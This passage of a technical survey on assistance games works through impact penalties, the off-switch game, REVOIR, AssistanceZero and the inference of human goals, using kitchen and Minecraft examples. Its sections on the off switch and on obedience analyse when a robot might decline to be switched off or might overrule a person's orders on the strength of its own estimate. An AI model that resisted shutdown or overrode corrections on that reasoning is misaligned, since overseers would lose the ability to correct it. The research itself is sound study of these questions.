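
*p*/(1 − *p*) × (average ability if it had done nothing − average ability now)

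The robot subtracts a third of the lost ability at each step if *p* is 0.25, and all of it if *p* is 0.5, because it will then probably need that ability soon. If bread for tomorrow's breakfast is one of the candidates, the robot would be penalized for using the last of the flour but not for washing the pie dish.

Someone still has to decide what "doing nothing" means, and the paper describes choosing this baseline as more of an art than a science. If the robot does nothing, the strawberries go mouldy, so a robot that compares itself with that baseline gets no penalty for letting them rot.

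### Can a finished crust change the answer?

Alice may come home wanting a crumble, see the crust, and ask for a pie because she doesn't want to waste the robot's work. The delayed specification game excludes this case by assuming that what the person says doesn't depend on the state of the kitchen.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that she wants a crumble, and that when she does, she would politely hide it half the time if she saw a crust. After making a crust, the robot will hear "pie" 90% of the time, and in one ninth of those cases she wanted a crumble. If it takes her at her word, it will serve the wrong dessert one time in ten, count those evenings as successes, and become more confident about making the crust next time.

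Alice may have a good reason to change her mind. The crust means a pie will be ready sooner, and she may really prefer a quick pie to a slow crumble. Her reward function is the same as before, but her options have changed. The robot can't tell from her answer alone whether she has changed her mind for this reason or out of politeness.

The robot could ask Alice what she would like before she sees the crust, or tell her that the dough will keep until tomorrow. It could also update its belief using a model of Alice in which the state of the kitchen affects what she says, though it would need some evidence of how polite she is. The remedy Armstrong and colleagues proposed for leading questions would also work in principle. The robot would aim for the dessert Alice would have named if it had made nothing.

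The simplest repair is to add crumble to the candidates and look for the commitment point again. Pie crust and crumble topping both start with rubbing butter into flour. The recipes diverge when the robot adds water to make dough or sugar to make crumble, so it can rub in the butter while Alice is out and stop before adding either.

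## When is it better to guess and let the person correct the result?

An assistant that acts on a guess also learns what the person wants from how they respond. Suppose the robot bakes an apple pie without asking Alice which kind she wants. If she says she wanted cherry, the robot learns what it would have learned by asking. If she takes a slice, it learns that apple was right.

Guessing also takes less of Alice's attention than asking. A robot that asks needs a reply every time, while one that bakes apple when it is 60% sure she wants it needs a reply only on the 40% of evenings when it is wrong. But then somebody has to deal with the wrong pie. The simplest model of correction avoids this problem by assuming that the person can stop the action before it happens.

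### What a veto is worth

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a robot three options. It can act without consulting the person, switch itself off, or announce what it wants to do and wait for the person to allow the action or switch the robot off. The action is worth *U* to the person, and switching off is worth 0. The person knows *U*, but the robot has only a belief about it.

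1. If the robot decides alone, it expects E[*U*] from acting and 0 from switching off, so the best it can do is max(E[*U*], 0).
2. If it waits, a person who judges well lets the action through when *U* is positive and blocks it when *U* is negative. She ends up with max(*U*, 0), so the robot expects E[max(*U*, 0)].
3. The gain from waiting is the difference:

E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0)

This is again the value of the information in the person's yes or no, so it is never negative. It is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be good or bad.

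Suppose the robot is considering using the cherries in the fridge. There is a 60% chance that Alice would be pleased, in which case using them is worth 5, and a 40% chance that she is saving them, in which case it is worth −4. If the robot goes ahead, the expected value is 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 4 = 1.4. If it tells her first and she judges well, the expected value rises to 0.6 × 5 = 3, because her veto prevents the expected loss of 1.6.

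The off-switch game has no penalty for waiting. But in the kitchen of the worked example, a question and the step it takes carry a total penalty of 1.5, so asking permission to use the cherries would be barely worthwhile.

The veto is worth more when the robot is less sure of *U*. If its belief about *U* is a normal distribution with a mean of 1, the gain from the veto is 0.004 when the standard deviation is 0.5, 0.40 when it is 2, and 1.15 when it is 4. The gain shrinks when the action looks better, falling from 0.40 to 0.06 if the mean rises to 3 and the standard deviation stays at 2.

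### When the person judges badly

The derivation applies when the person blocks exactly the bad actions. Suppose Alice gives the wrong answer about the cherries with probability *e*, perhaps because she is on the phone. Waiting is then worth 3(1 − *e*) − 1.6*e*, which beats going ahead only if *e* is below about 35%.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more forgiving model, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The probability that the person lets the action through is

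π(*U*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*U*/β))

where a larger β means a less reliable person. With β = 2, Alice approves the use of the cherries 92% of the time if she is happy to have them used, and blocks it 88% of the time if she isn't. Waiting is worth 2.58. With β = 10, these figures fall to 62% and 60%, and waiting is worth 1.23, which is less than the 1.4 the robot expects from going ahead.

If the robot's belief is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the gain from waiting is

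σ² · E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| · Pr(*C*)

Here π′ measures how quickly the person's approval rises as the action gets better, and *C* is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the person adds by responding to how good the action is. The second is what the robot would lose if the switch were triggered at random. A robot should defer when the first term is larger.

Their example of when a robot shouldn't let a person switch it off is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car is nearly certain what it should do, and the toddler has little idea when to press a big red button. A robot that is completely certain of *U* gains nothing by waiting for anyone, and loses something if the person might press the wrong button. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) has a similar result for a model in which the person first communicates her preferences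 and the robot uses them to estimate *U*. Unless the person is fully rational, the robot leaves its off switch working only if it is uncertain about *U*.

In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, robots did best on average when their uncertainty matched what the evidence supported. Greater uncertainty made them more willing to wait but less useful, because a robot that ignores good evidence proposes worse actions. The extra uncertainty did more damage when the robot had more actions to choose from.

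The person also has to know enough to judge the result. If the robot has seen that the cherries are mouldy and Alice hasn't, her approval means little. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), where each side may see only part of the situation, the robot can always defer to a rational person who sees everything, and it need never defer when it sees everything itself. Between these cases, the robot's incentives are harder to predict, and giving the person more information, or the robot less, can even make the robot less willing to defer.

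Alice's veto has another limitation, which is that it stops an action without saying what she wants instead.

### Offers that the person can ignore

Fern and colleagues studied a setting in which the assistant acts and the person is free to ignore the result. They call it a helper action Markov decision process. At each step, the assistant prepares for one action the person might take next. If she considers that action good for her goal, she takes it and gains a reward of 1. Otherwise, she carries on as she would have without help, and there is no penalty for the mistake. In their examples, the assistant opens doors for somebody walking between rooms, or offers shortcuts to folders on a computer. In the kitchen, the robot could set out cherries as the next ingredient while Alice cooks, and she could ignore them if she wanted apples.

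The assistant's *regret* is the extra reward it would have earned if it had known the goal. The person would then have accepted every offer, so the regret is the number of offers the person turns down.

Their policy for the assistant is simple. It crosses off every goal that doesn't fit what the person has done so far. Then it makes the offer that suits the largest share of the remaining probability. It never asks anything and never plans ahead, but its expected regret is no more than the entropy of the starting belief. The proof takes a few steps:

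1. Suppose the person rejects an offer that suited at least half of the remaining probability. All those goals are now ruled out, so at most half is left.
2. Suppose instead the offer suited less than half. Whatever she did instead can't have suited more, or the assistant would have offered that. So again less than half is left.
3. After *n* rejections, at most 1/2ⁿ of the original probability remains. The true goal is still in it, so the starting probability of that goal was at most 1/2ⁿ.
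4. The number of rejections is therefore at most log₂(1/*P*(*g*)), where *P*(*g*) is the starting probability of the true goal *g*. The average of this over all the goals is the entropy.

If the robot starts by giving apple a probability of 0.6 and the other two fillings 0.2 each, the bound implies that Alice rejects no offers if she wants apple and at most two if she wants another filling. The entropy of these starting probabilities is 1.37 bits. With 1,000 equally likely folders, the assistant makes at most nine wrong offers, however long the person spends clicking, and with a million folders it makes at most 19. Finding one folder among 1,000 would take about ten yes-or-no questions.

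No assistant can do much better in the worst case. Fern and colleagues construct a problem in which the person's path forks repeatedly and the assistant has an even chance of being wrong at each fork. Every policy then has an expected regret of at least ½ log₂ |*G*|, where |*G*| is the number of goals. For eight goals, that is 1.5 wrong offers. They also show that a wrong starting belief raises the bound only by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the assistant's starting probabilities are from the true ones. An assistant with no idea which goals are likely can treat them all as equally likely and still make at most log₂ |*G*| wrong offers.

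Finding the optimal policy is as hard here as in the general model. But this matters much less because the person can reject guesses without penalty, so an assistant that guesses greedily is close to optimal.

Guessing works well in this model for two reasons. A wrong offer loses only a bonus, and the person's next action then shows something about what she wanted, so she corrects the assistant without meaning to. Both reasons assume that the person is competent, recognises useful help, and loses nothing when the help is useless. The last assumption is rarely quite true. If reading a useless shortcut wastes half as much time as a good one saves, the assistant should offer a shortcut only when it is more than one third sure that it is useful. An unwanted apple pie is much harder to ignore than a useless shortcut, because baking it uses up the flour.

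### How REVOIR weighs a question against a correction

Requests to a chatbot usually fall somewhere between the two models. The user can't block a wrong answer before it arrives, and reading it takes time, but a one-line reply may be enough to fix it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call their method for this situation REVOIR, for Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning. A language model supplies every estimate it needs:

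1. The model writes five guesses at what the user means. For the question "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?", it might list the 1947 film, the 1994 remake and a few television versions. It then rates from 0 to 10 how well each guess fits the conversation, and the rescaled ratings become the belief.
2. To value asking, it writes five possible questions and imagines the replies to each, much as the clarify-or-commit method does. The value of a question is the average quality of the answer it could give after a reply, minus the cost of the question and the reply.
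3. To value acting, it drafts an answer and scores it from 0 to 1 against each intent. The average score, minus the cost of reading the answer, is the immediate value. If the user can correct it, there is another term:

value of acting = immediate value + *P*(correction) × (expected value of a second attempt − cost of the correction)

4. It asks the best question if that has the higher value, and otherwise gives the answer.

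The penalty for a message's length is zero up to a word budget, then rises steadily until it reaches 1 at twice the budget.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistant thinks the user means the 1947 film with probability 0.6, the remake with probability 0.3 and a television version with probability 0.1, and that a right answer scores 0.8 and a wrong one 0. Answering "Edmund Gwenn", who played Santa in 1947, has an expected immediate value of 0.48. Asking which version the user means leads to an answer worth 0.8. If the conversation ends with the answer, asking is better.

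If the user can correct the answer, there is a 40% chance of a second attempt worth 0.8. This raises the value of acting to 0.48 + 0.32 = 0.8, the same as for asking. Suppose each question or correction reduces the value by 0.1. Asking is then worth 0.70, because it always requires a question. Acting is worth 0.76, because it requires a correction only 40% of the time, so REVOIR gives the answer.

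The method approximates *P*(correction) as one minus the probability of the most likely intent, which assumes that the user always objects to a wrong answer. A model that assigns 95% probability to the wrong reading therefore estimates only a 5% chance of correction. This overconfidence does little harm if the user objects, because the model can then try again, but it does harm if the user says nothing.

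### Results with corrections and without

The test of REVOIR used CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 questions that each have several possible meanings. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, was given the intended meaning and played the user. It also graded the final answers from 0 to 1. In one version, the conversation ended as soon as the assistant answered. In the other, the user could reply with a one-sentence correction and the assistant could try again.

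The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, with REVOIR and its uncertainty-reducing variant on their tightest word budget. ReAct is a common prompting method in which a model alternates between written reasoning and actions.

| Method | Questions, no corrections possible | Score | Questions + corrections, when possible | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR | 1.94 | 0.537 | 1.00 + 1.25 | 0.564 |
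| REVOIR, but rewarded only for reducing uncertainty | 1.96 | 0.526 | 2.24 + 1.39 | 0.560 |
| Ask until the belief is concentrated enough | 3.86 | 0.522 | 9.91 + 1.95 | 0.541 |
| ReAct | 3.80 | 0.541 | 4.45 + 0.64 | 0.568 |
| Answer at once and take no corrections | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |

When corrections became possible, REVOIR asked half as many questions, while the other methods that asked questions asked more. REVOIR's total interruptions, counting both questions and corrections, rose slightly on this budget but fell on all six larger budgets, from 5.57 to 3.85 on the largest.

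ReAct's answers scored slightly higher than REVOIR's, but ReAct interrupted about five times, compared with about two for REVOIR. So REVOIR's advantage with this model depends on how much people mind being interrupted. With a larger Llama model and with GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, REVOIR also beat ReAct on correctness.

The method in the last row answers at once but never gets a correction. A pure test of guess and correct would need an assistant that answers at once, takes corrections and never asks. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether REVOIR's one remaining question per conversation was worth asking.

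The researchers also ran ReAct with GPT-5.4-mini at five reasoning-effort settings, which control how much the model reasons before it replies. Above the "low" setting, it asked for very few clarifications, and its answers improved only a little and unevenly. Other reasoning models behaved similarly. The researchers believe the models used the extra reasoning to compose a better answer rather than to check whether they had understood the question.

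Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, answered every version of the question at once. To the question about Santa, it listed the actors from four different productions. When the model used some reasoning effort, these direct answers beat every method that involved talking to the user. This resembles the bartender who lists the whole menu in the experiment by Tsvilodub and colleagues, except that the long list counted against the bartender, while the graders here did not take points off for length.

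No real users took part, so the researchers had people from their university read recorded conversations and say whether the last answer would have satisfied them. These readers, who knew what the user had meant, agreed with the simulated user on 72 of 89 conversations, but they rejected only eight of the 18 answers that the simulated user had rejected. In six of the disagreements, the answer looked satisfactory but conflicted with the intended meaning. Real people may therefore accept some wrong answers that the simulated user would have corrected, which would make guessing look better in the experiment than it is.

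REVOIR's more impressive scores come from ADAPT, a benchmark of cooking tasks in a simulated household. The assistant must make something like an omelette for a user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. The score is the share of these preferences that the result satisfies. All the methods here used Llama-3.1-70B.

| Assistant | Preferences satisfied | Questions per task |
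|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 27.5% | 0 |
| Fine-tuned to ask useful questions | 44.1% | 9.8 |
| REVOIR, with no examples | 51.5% | 2.0 |
| Always asks | 52.1% | 22.2 |
| REVOIR, with examples of other users' preferences | 58.8% | 2.1 |
| Knows the preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

REVOIR scored 56.0% on users whose preferences were not among the examples, and the fine-tuned policy scored 42.9%. REVOIR needed no training and asked roughly a fifth as many questions. Its lead over the assistant that always asks comes from the examples and disappears without them.

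REVOIR's results also depended heavily on how it stored its belief. The version in the table keeps a separate probability for each possible preference. A version that instead kept probabilities for a handful of complete preference lists did no better than ReAct without examples, at around 35%.

These results support asking well, not guessing and correcting. Nobody could correct the assistant in ADAPT, and REVOIR had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, as a two-phase reward learner would. The methods REVOIR beat could ask questions during the task.

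### Should the assistant obey every correction?

So far the robot has assumed that Alice's corrections always reflect what she wants, but she may make mistakes when she is tired or distracted. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines what a robot gains by taking this into account. In the paper's model, a person gives an order at every step and the robot decides whether to follow it. She knows what she wants but sometimes gives the wrong order. One robot always obeys, while another estimates her reward function from all her orders so far and does what is best under that estimate.

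Suppose Alice likes either apple or cherry pie better, her taste never changes, and she names the pie she likes better 80% of the time. An obedient robot bakes the right pie 80% of the time and never improves. A second robot infers her taste from all her orders. It obeys her first order too, because that is its only evidence. But after nine orders for apple and one for cherry, the odds are 65,536 to 1 that she prefers apple, so it bakes apple even when she orders cherry. If the right pie is worth 10 and the wrong one 0, the second robot eventually earns 2 more per evening on average than the obedient one.

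Milli and colleagues prove that a robot that has the right model and plans for its average estimate of the reward does at least as well as an obedient one, and that the two behave identically only if the person's orders are always right. The robot can do better only by sometimes disobeying. The less reliable the person is, the more the robot can eventually gain, but the longer that takes. If Alice named the right pie only 60% of the time, the eventual gain would be 4 per evening, but each order would multiply the odds by 1.5 instead of 4.

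All of this reverses if the robot's model of Alice is wrong. Perhaps she does like apple best but wants a change after nine apple pies. If none of the robot's candidate rewards includes variety, it will calculate its odds of 65,536 to 1 correctly but from a false assumption, and it will overrule her when she has a good reason for her order.

In their simulations, a robot whose model left out things the person cared about could do worse than an obedient robot. A robot whose model included irrelevant things still did better than an obedient one, and it obeyed more often than a robot with exactly the right model. A designer who is unsure whether Alice cares about variety should therefore include it. Hadfield-Menell (2021) adds in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* that a robot with an incomplete model keeps making such mistakes indefinitely, however many orders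 Alice gives.

Some orders reveal that the model is incomplete. Suppose Alice tells the robot to leave the finished pie in a warm oven, because a guest is late. If none of the candidate rewards gives any weight to keeping food warm, none of them makes this the best thing to do, and the robot takes the pie out. A sensible robot would suspect its list of candidates instead. Milli and colleagues turn this into a test:

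1. For a trial period, such as the first ten orders, the robot obeys everything.
2. For each order, it works out whether it would have obeyed if that had been the only order it had ever heard.
3. If the answer is nearly always yes, it starts using its own estimate. If not, it goes on obeying.

In simulations, robots with this test did better than robots without it when their models were incomplete, and just as well when their models were complete. The test estimates the reward by maximum likelihood, which means picking the reward that makes the person's orders most probable. A robot that uses this method will obey the person's first order if any reward-inferring robot would, provided that the person makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. It also doesn't need to know how error-prone she is. The theoretically optimal robot, which averages over its whole belief about the reward, has neither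 advantage.

Each round in the simulations was independent, so disobeying had no lasting consequences. In a real kitchen, Alice might stop correcting a robot that overruled her, and the robot would lose its best source of evidence. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but for now should err on the side of obedience.

A correction can also contain a claim about the world, on which the person has no special authority. If Alice says "not that jar, that's the salt", the robot can check by tasting it. *Knowing When to Yield* (2026) deals with household tasks in which such claims may be false, and the assistant has to choose between inspecting the world and asking the speaker. The assistant can't find out which pies Alice likes by inspecting the world, so it can only ask her or rely on what she has asked for before.

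### Noticing, stating and undoing a mistake

Guess and correct works well when the person notices the error, can state it cheaply and can have it undone cheaply.

Alice would easily notice a cherry pie in place of an apple pie, but she could easily miss sugar in place of sweetener. Suppose that, in the worked example's kitchen where the robot only has to redo the filling, an error she doesn't notice scores −2.5, the same as a wrong pie with no chance of correction. If the robot is 60% sure of its guess, she must notice at least 78% of its errors for guessing to beat making the crust and then asking. If it is choosing among three equally likely options, she must notice at least 97%.

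Asking questions can make people less watchful. In an experiment in *Is That Clear?* (2026), participants whose assistant asked clarifying questions felt better understood and requested fewer changes afterwards. But they also spent less time checking its responses and were more likely to accept wrong ones. An assistant that asks about one detail and guesses the rest may therefore get fewer corrections to its guesses.

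The assistant can make errors easier to spot by saying what it assumed. According to a rule in OpenAI's specification for its models, reproduced in *SpecEval* (2025), trivial questions may be better "stated as an assumption that the user can correct". For example, Alice is more likely to notice the sugar if the robot tells her about it.

A correction takes more effort when the person has more to explain, but a more informative one can lead to fewer wrong guesses. Suppose there are 100 equally likely desserts. If Alice names the one she wanted, the robot is wrong 0.99 times on average. If she says only "no", it is wrong 49.5 times on average. In the model of Fern and colleagues, she says nothing, but the robot sees what she does next, so it makes at most six wrong offers. Correcting the plan of a whole house would take much longer than correcting the choice of a pie. Corrections may also be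 awkward to give, for example when a guest doesn't like to complain about the food.

*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) compares two things a robot can do after a failure: carry out the repair it thinks is right, or ask a person first. A correct repair has a penalty of 1, a wrong one has an extra penalty of 10 because the robot has to undo it and start again, and a question has a penalty of 3. If the robot's diagnosis is right 40% of the time, the average penalty is 7.0 for acting and 5.4 for asking, so it should ask. If the diagnosis is right 80% of the time, the averages are 3.0 and 4.8, so it should act. Acting is the better choice when the diagnosis is right more than 59% of the time.

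The total penalty for asking is more than 4 because people don't always give useful answers. The totals are consistent with a person who gives the right diagnosis 80% of the time, is no help 15% of the time and is wrong 5% of the time. If the extra penalty for a wrong repair were 3 instead of 10, the robot should never ask this person, however poor its own diagnosis.

OpenAI's rule makes the same exception for mistakes that are hard to reverse, such as a mistaken payment or a text meant for a spouse that goes to an ex. The assistant can still guess in these cases if it shows the person the payment or message and waits for approval before sending it.

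## Can the assistant learn what is wanted by watching instead of asking?

An assistant can often work out what a person wants by watching her, provided she is doing part of the job herself. Shah et al. list this among the advantages of assistance over reward learning. If Alice is baking alongside the robot, asking her a question is less useful, because the robot may soon get the same information without interrupting her.

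### What the robot learns when Alice fetches cherries

The robot is rolling out the crust and gives each filling a probability of one third. Alice goes to the fridge and comes back with the cherries. Suppose she would do this with probability 0.8 if she wanted a cherry pie, and 0.1 if she wanted either of the other pies, because she sometimes snacks on cherries.

| Filling | Belief before | Chance that she fetches cherries | Product | Belief after |
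|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 0.333 | 0.1 | 0.033 | 0.1 |
| Blueberry | 0.333 | 0.1 | 0.033 | 0.1 |
| Cherry | 0.333 | 0.8 | 0.267 | 0.8 |

A truthful answer was worth 6.67 before she opened the fridge, but now it is worth 10 − 8 = 2. In the worked example, guessing was better than asking once the most likely filling had a probability above 0.73, even if a mistake meant redoing the whole pie. So asking was the robot's best plan before her trip, but now it should start pitting cherries.

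The result depends on what the robot believed before. If it had already seen the bag of apples, it would have started with apple at 0.6 and the others at 0.2 each, and the cherries would raise the probability of cherry only to 0.67. That is just short of the threshold, so the robot should still ask, or keep working on the crust and see what she does next. If she then picks up the cherry pitter, which she is ten times as likely to do when she wants cherry, the probability rises to 0.95.

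The robot can also calculate in advance how much watching is worth. Suppose Alice always fetches one fruit, and it is the right one 80% of the time. After watching her, the robot can make a pie with an expected value of 8, compared with 3.33 now. Watching is therefore worth 4.67, which is 70% of the value of a direct answer, and it doesn't require anyone to stop and reply.

### When her actions fit every goal

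If Alice starts by mixing dough, the robot learns nothing about which filling she wants, because she would mix dough for any pie. Reward-robust steps like this one are useful whichever pie she wants, so the robot can safely take them but learns nothing about her choice by watching her take them.

*Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) describes this as a general problem. Many goals begin with the same actions, so passive watching is unreliable. The paper proposes that the robot plan a few steps ahead and guide the person to a point where her next action will show which goal she has. In the kitchen, the robot could take over the dough so that Alice moves on to the fruit sooner. But it must not influence which fruit she picks. If it hid the apples, her choice would not reliably show which fruit she wanted.

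The robot also has to decide how much evidence it needs before committing to a goal. *MindZero* (2026) describes a helper that watches somebody put together two blocks of particular colours and tries to speed up the work. If it infers the goal late, there is little left to help with. If it commits early to the wrong goal, it can incur a large penalty when it has to change course. Reward-robust steps make this choice easier because they let the robot help while it waits for better evidence.

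### Building a house that only one player can see

AssistanceZero, the Minecraft assistant built by Laidlaw and colleagues, has to learn the goal by watching because it can't send messages. It can only move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each holding one of ten block types, counting air. The person sees the goal house as a transparent blueprint over the game, but the assistant can't see the blueprint. Each correct placement or removal earns the pair 1 point, and each incorrect one loses them 1.

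Its neural network predicts how likely each block type is at every location in the finished house, instead of keeping a probability for each of the 10^400 or so possible houses. If it predicts a 70% chance of brick at some spot in a wall, placing a brick there has an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

The researchers first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that learns directly from rewards. Most of the blocks the assistant placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. They suspected that it was too hard to learn to predict the house and to act on the prediction from the same noisy rewards. AssistanceZero separates the two. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go, and it chooses each action as follows:

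1. The network reads the history of the game. It predicts the goal house, the person's next action, the future reward and which moves look promising for the assistant.
2. A search simulates one of the promising moves, draws the person's action from the predictions, and scores both moves against the predicted house.
3. The network updates its predictions after the simulated moves, and the search continues until it reaches a position it hasn't tried. There the network's estimate of future reward stands in for the rest of the game.
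4. After many simulations, the assistant favours the move that the search tried most often.

The third step lets the search account for the assistant knowing more later. This is planning around future answers, with the person's actions as the answers. In training, a simulated person builds a known house, so the network's predictions can be checked against that house and the person's actual moves.

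The researchers first tested the assistants with a simulated person who, working alone, took 200 building actions and completed 71% of the house. With AssistanceZero, the person took 158 actions and the pair completed 80%. With the best version of PPO, the person still took 191 actions. AssistanceZero did just as well when the researchers switched off the search after training, so the network had learned to make the search's choices itself. A version without memory of earlier steps barely helped, which suggests that the assistant relies on what it has seen the person do.

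The simulated person had to behave like a real one. Models of people that assumed nearly perfect play built much faster than real players and produced the worst assistants. The researchers got better assistants from a model that combined search with imitation of 18 recorded sessions of five people building houses, and they used that model for the rest of their experiments.

### Comparison with other training methods

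Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained much like language models. The pretrained assistant learned to predict a person's next action without seeing the goal, and acted only when it was confident, much like code autocomplete. The fine-tuned assistant started from the same network, then learned to imitate an experienced player who had helped people build.

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
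|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Pretrained | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

These results come from 1,000 games with the better simulated person. AssistanceZero's lead is large, but the fine-tuned assistant had only nine sessions of expert help to imitate, and more sessions might have narrowed the gap. The researchers also didn't test full reinforcement learning from human feedback, which would require people to judge single actions. It is hard to say, for example, whether one step to the left was better than one step up.

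Then 16 people each built a house five times. The first was for practice, and the other four were in random order, one alone and one with each of three assistants. Nobody told them which assistant was which. They rated the assistants' helpfulness on a five-point scale, giving the fine-tuned assistant 1.7 on average, AssistanceZero 3.1 and an expert human player 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. The participants could see exactly what they were supposed to build, so the study doesn't cover people who are vague about what they want.

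### What AssistanceZero does when it is wrong

AssistanceZero's behaviour resembles acting robustly first and then guessing and correcting. It watches the person outline the foundation and then digs the foundation out, which requires very little knowledge of the rest of the house. Later it infers the shape of the roof from the person's first blocks and finishes the roof while she works elsewhere.

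In one game, the assistant built the walls too tall. The person broke one of the extra blocks, and the assistant broke the others. A Bayesian update explains why one broken block can be enough evidence. Suppose the assistant thinks the person wants walls four blocks high with probability 0.9 and three blocks high with probability 0.1. A person who wants four rows might break a block in the top row by accident, say with probability 0.01, while one who wants three rows would break one with probability 0.5. Once a block is broken, the odds go from 9 to 1 in favour of four rows to about 5.6 to 1 in favour of three. If the house is six blocks square, the top row has 20 blocks, so the person removes one and the assistant removes the other 19.

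The scoring favours guessing, because removing a wrong block wins back the point that placing it lost.

This assistant could not ask how tall the walls should be, so the experiment can't show whether watching is better than asking. Describing a whole house in words would take a long time, but a question about one wall is short. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots the same way, with messages as the actions, and expect the resulting assistants to have a reason to ask clarifying questions.

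### Settling the goal with one action

AssistanceZero gathers evidence over hundreds of steps, but *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* studies games where a single action can provide enough. In one game, a person and a robot take turns adding one block each to a stack of two, and only the person knows which of two shapes they are building. The wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1.

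Suppose the robot gives the wide shape a probability of 0.2 and assumes that the person builds as if she were alone. If she wants the wide shape, she always puts her block at the side. If she wants the tall one, both positions are equally good, so she picks the side half the time. When she puts the block at the side, the probability of the wide shape rises to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.33

The robot still gives the tall shape the higher probability, so it puts its block on top and finishes the tall shape. If she had put her block on top, the robot would have added one at the side, which also makes the tall shape. She can't get the wide shape, whatever she does, when its starting probability is below one third.

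The proposed robot works out what a person would do if she were trying to be understood by the naive one:

1. For each goal, it finds the best actions for a person building alone.
2. For each action she might take, it works out what the naive robot would believe and how likely that robot would be to make each reply, allowing for some randomness.
3. For each goal, it finds the action that would give her the best result with the naive robot.
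4. If every goal has its own action, and she loses nothing by using it, the robot treats the action as a signal for that goal and makes the best reply.

In the example, with a moderate amount of randomness, the naive robot replies with a side block 34% of the time if she uses the side, and with a top block 12% of the time if she uses the top. These are the expected rewards for the pair:

| What she wants | She puts her block at the side | She puts her block on top |
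|---|---|---|
| Wide shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| Tall shape | 1.32 | 1.76 |

She would place her block on the side for the wide shape and on top for the tall one. The new robot interprets her placement this way and finishes the right shape, no matter how low a probability it had given that shape before.

The paper proves that, when the conditions in the last step hold and both players reason perfectly, this pair of strategies is optimal for the whole game. The pair does as well as it would if the robot had known the goal all along, and no strategy can beat that. Computing the pair takes time proportional to the number of goals multiplied by the number of actions each player has. If two goals share a signal, the algorithm reports that it can't be used. The paper leaves such cases, which would take several steps to resolve, to future work.

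How much the robot learns also depends on how carefully the person acts. If she chooses the better action in the table 99% of the time when she wants the wide shape and 90% of the time when she wants the tall one, a side block raises the probability of the wide shape from 0.2 to 0.71. If she does so only 71% and 61% of the time, the probability rises to 0.31 and the robot still builds the tall shape.

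### When nothing on the list explains what she did

The person might also put her block far away from the others, which makes no sense for either shape. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* mentions this case in passing but does not analyze it. It predicts that the robot would lose confidence in its understanding of the situation and choose not to act.

Bayes' rule alone won't produce that behaviour. Suppose Alice takes a tin of sardines out of the cupboard, which she would do with probability 0.002 if she wanted apple pie and 0.001 if she wanted either of the others. Rescaling these probabilities gives a 50% belief that she wants apple. The robot has to check the probabilities before rescaling them, because if they are all tiny, she may not be making a pie.

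*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) develops this check for robot arms that learn from a person's demonstrations and pushes. The robot estimates how well its best candidate goal explains the person's actions, and learns less from them when the fit is poor. The method can't distinguish a missing goal from a wrong model of how she acts. In either case, a robot that can talk has a good reason to ask an open question, because none of its candidate goals explains her behavior well.

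### Is she teaching or just building?

A person who wants a robot to understand her goal acts differently from one who is only trying to complete the task. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) shows that a robot can infer the goal better by taking this into account. In its cooking example, the person waits on her second turn instead of adding spinach. The robot concludes that she wants soup, because if she wanted salad and were trying to make that clear, she would have added the spinach. In simulation, the pair cooked the right recipe 97% of the time when the person signaled in this way, compared with 46% when she acted as if the robot weren't learning from her.

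But the robot may not know whether she is signalling. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, compared the two possible mistakes. They call a person literal if she simply pursues the goal and pedagogic if she acts to teach it, and they name the robots after the kind of person they expect. They proved that a literal robot with a pedagogic person always does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal person. The proof has three steps:

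1. A literal robot does at least as well with a pedagogic person as with a literal one, because teaching means choosing actions that work better with that robot.
2. A literal robot is, by definition, the best partner for a literal person.
3. So a pedagogic robot with a literal person does no better than a literal robot with a literal person, which does no better than a literal robot with a pedagogic one.

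The block example illustrates the ranking. If the person wants the wide shape 20% of the time, the pair builds the right shape this often:

| | She signals | She simply builds |
|---|---|---|
| Robot expects signals | 100% | 60% |
| Robot expects her to simply build | 80% | 80% |

The literal robot gets 80% in both cases because it always builds the tall shape. The pedagogic robot drops to 60% with a literal person because she sometimes puts a block at the side while building a tall shape, which the robot takes as a signal.

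Milli and Dragan also tested the robots on data from 60 people who had moved through a grid with tiles of three colours, where each colour was either safe or dangerous. The original experimenters had told some participants that a learner would watch their route and that the learner's points would count towards their bonus. The robots had to infer from the routes which colours were safe. As the proof predicts, the pedagogic robot did worst when paired with literal people. The literal robot did slightly better than the pedagogic robot even with people who were trying to teach, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

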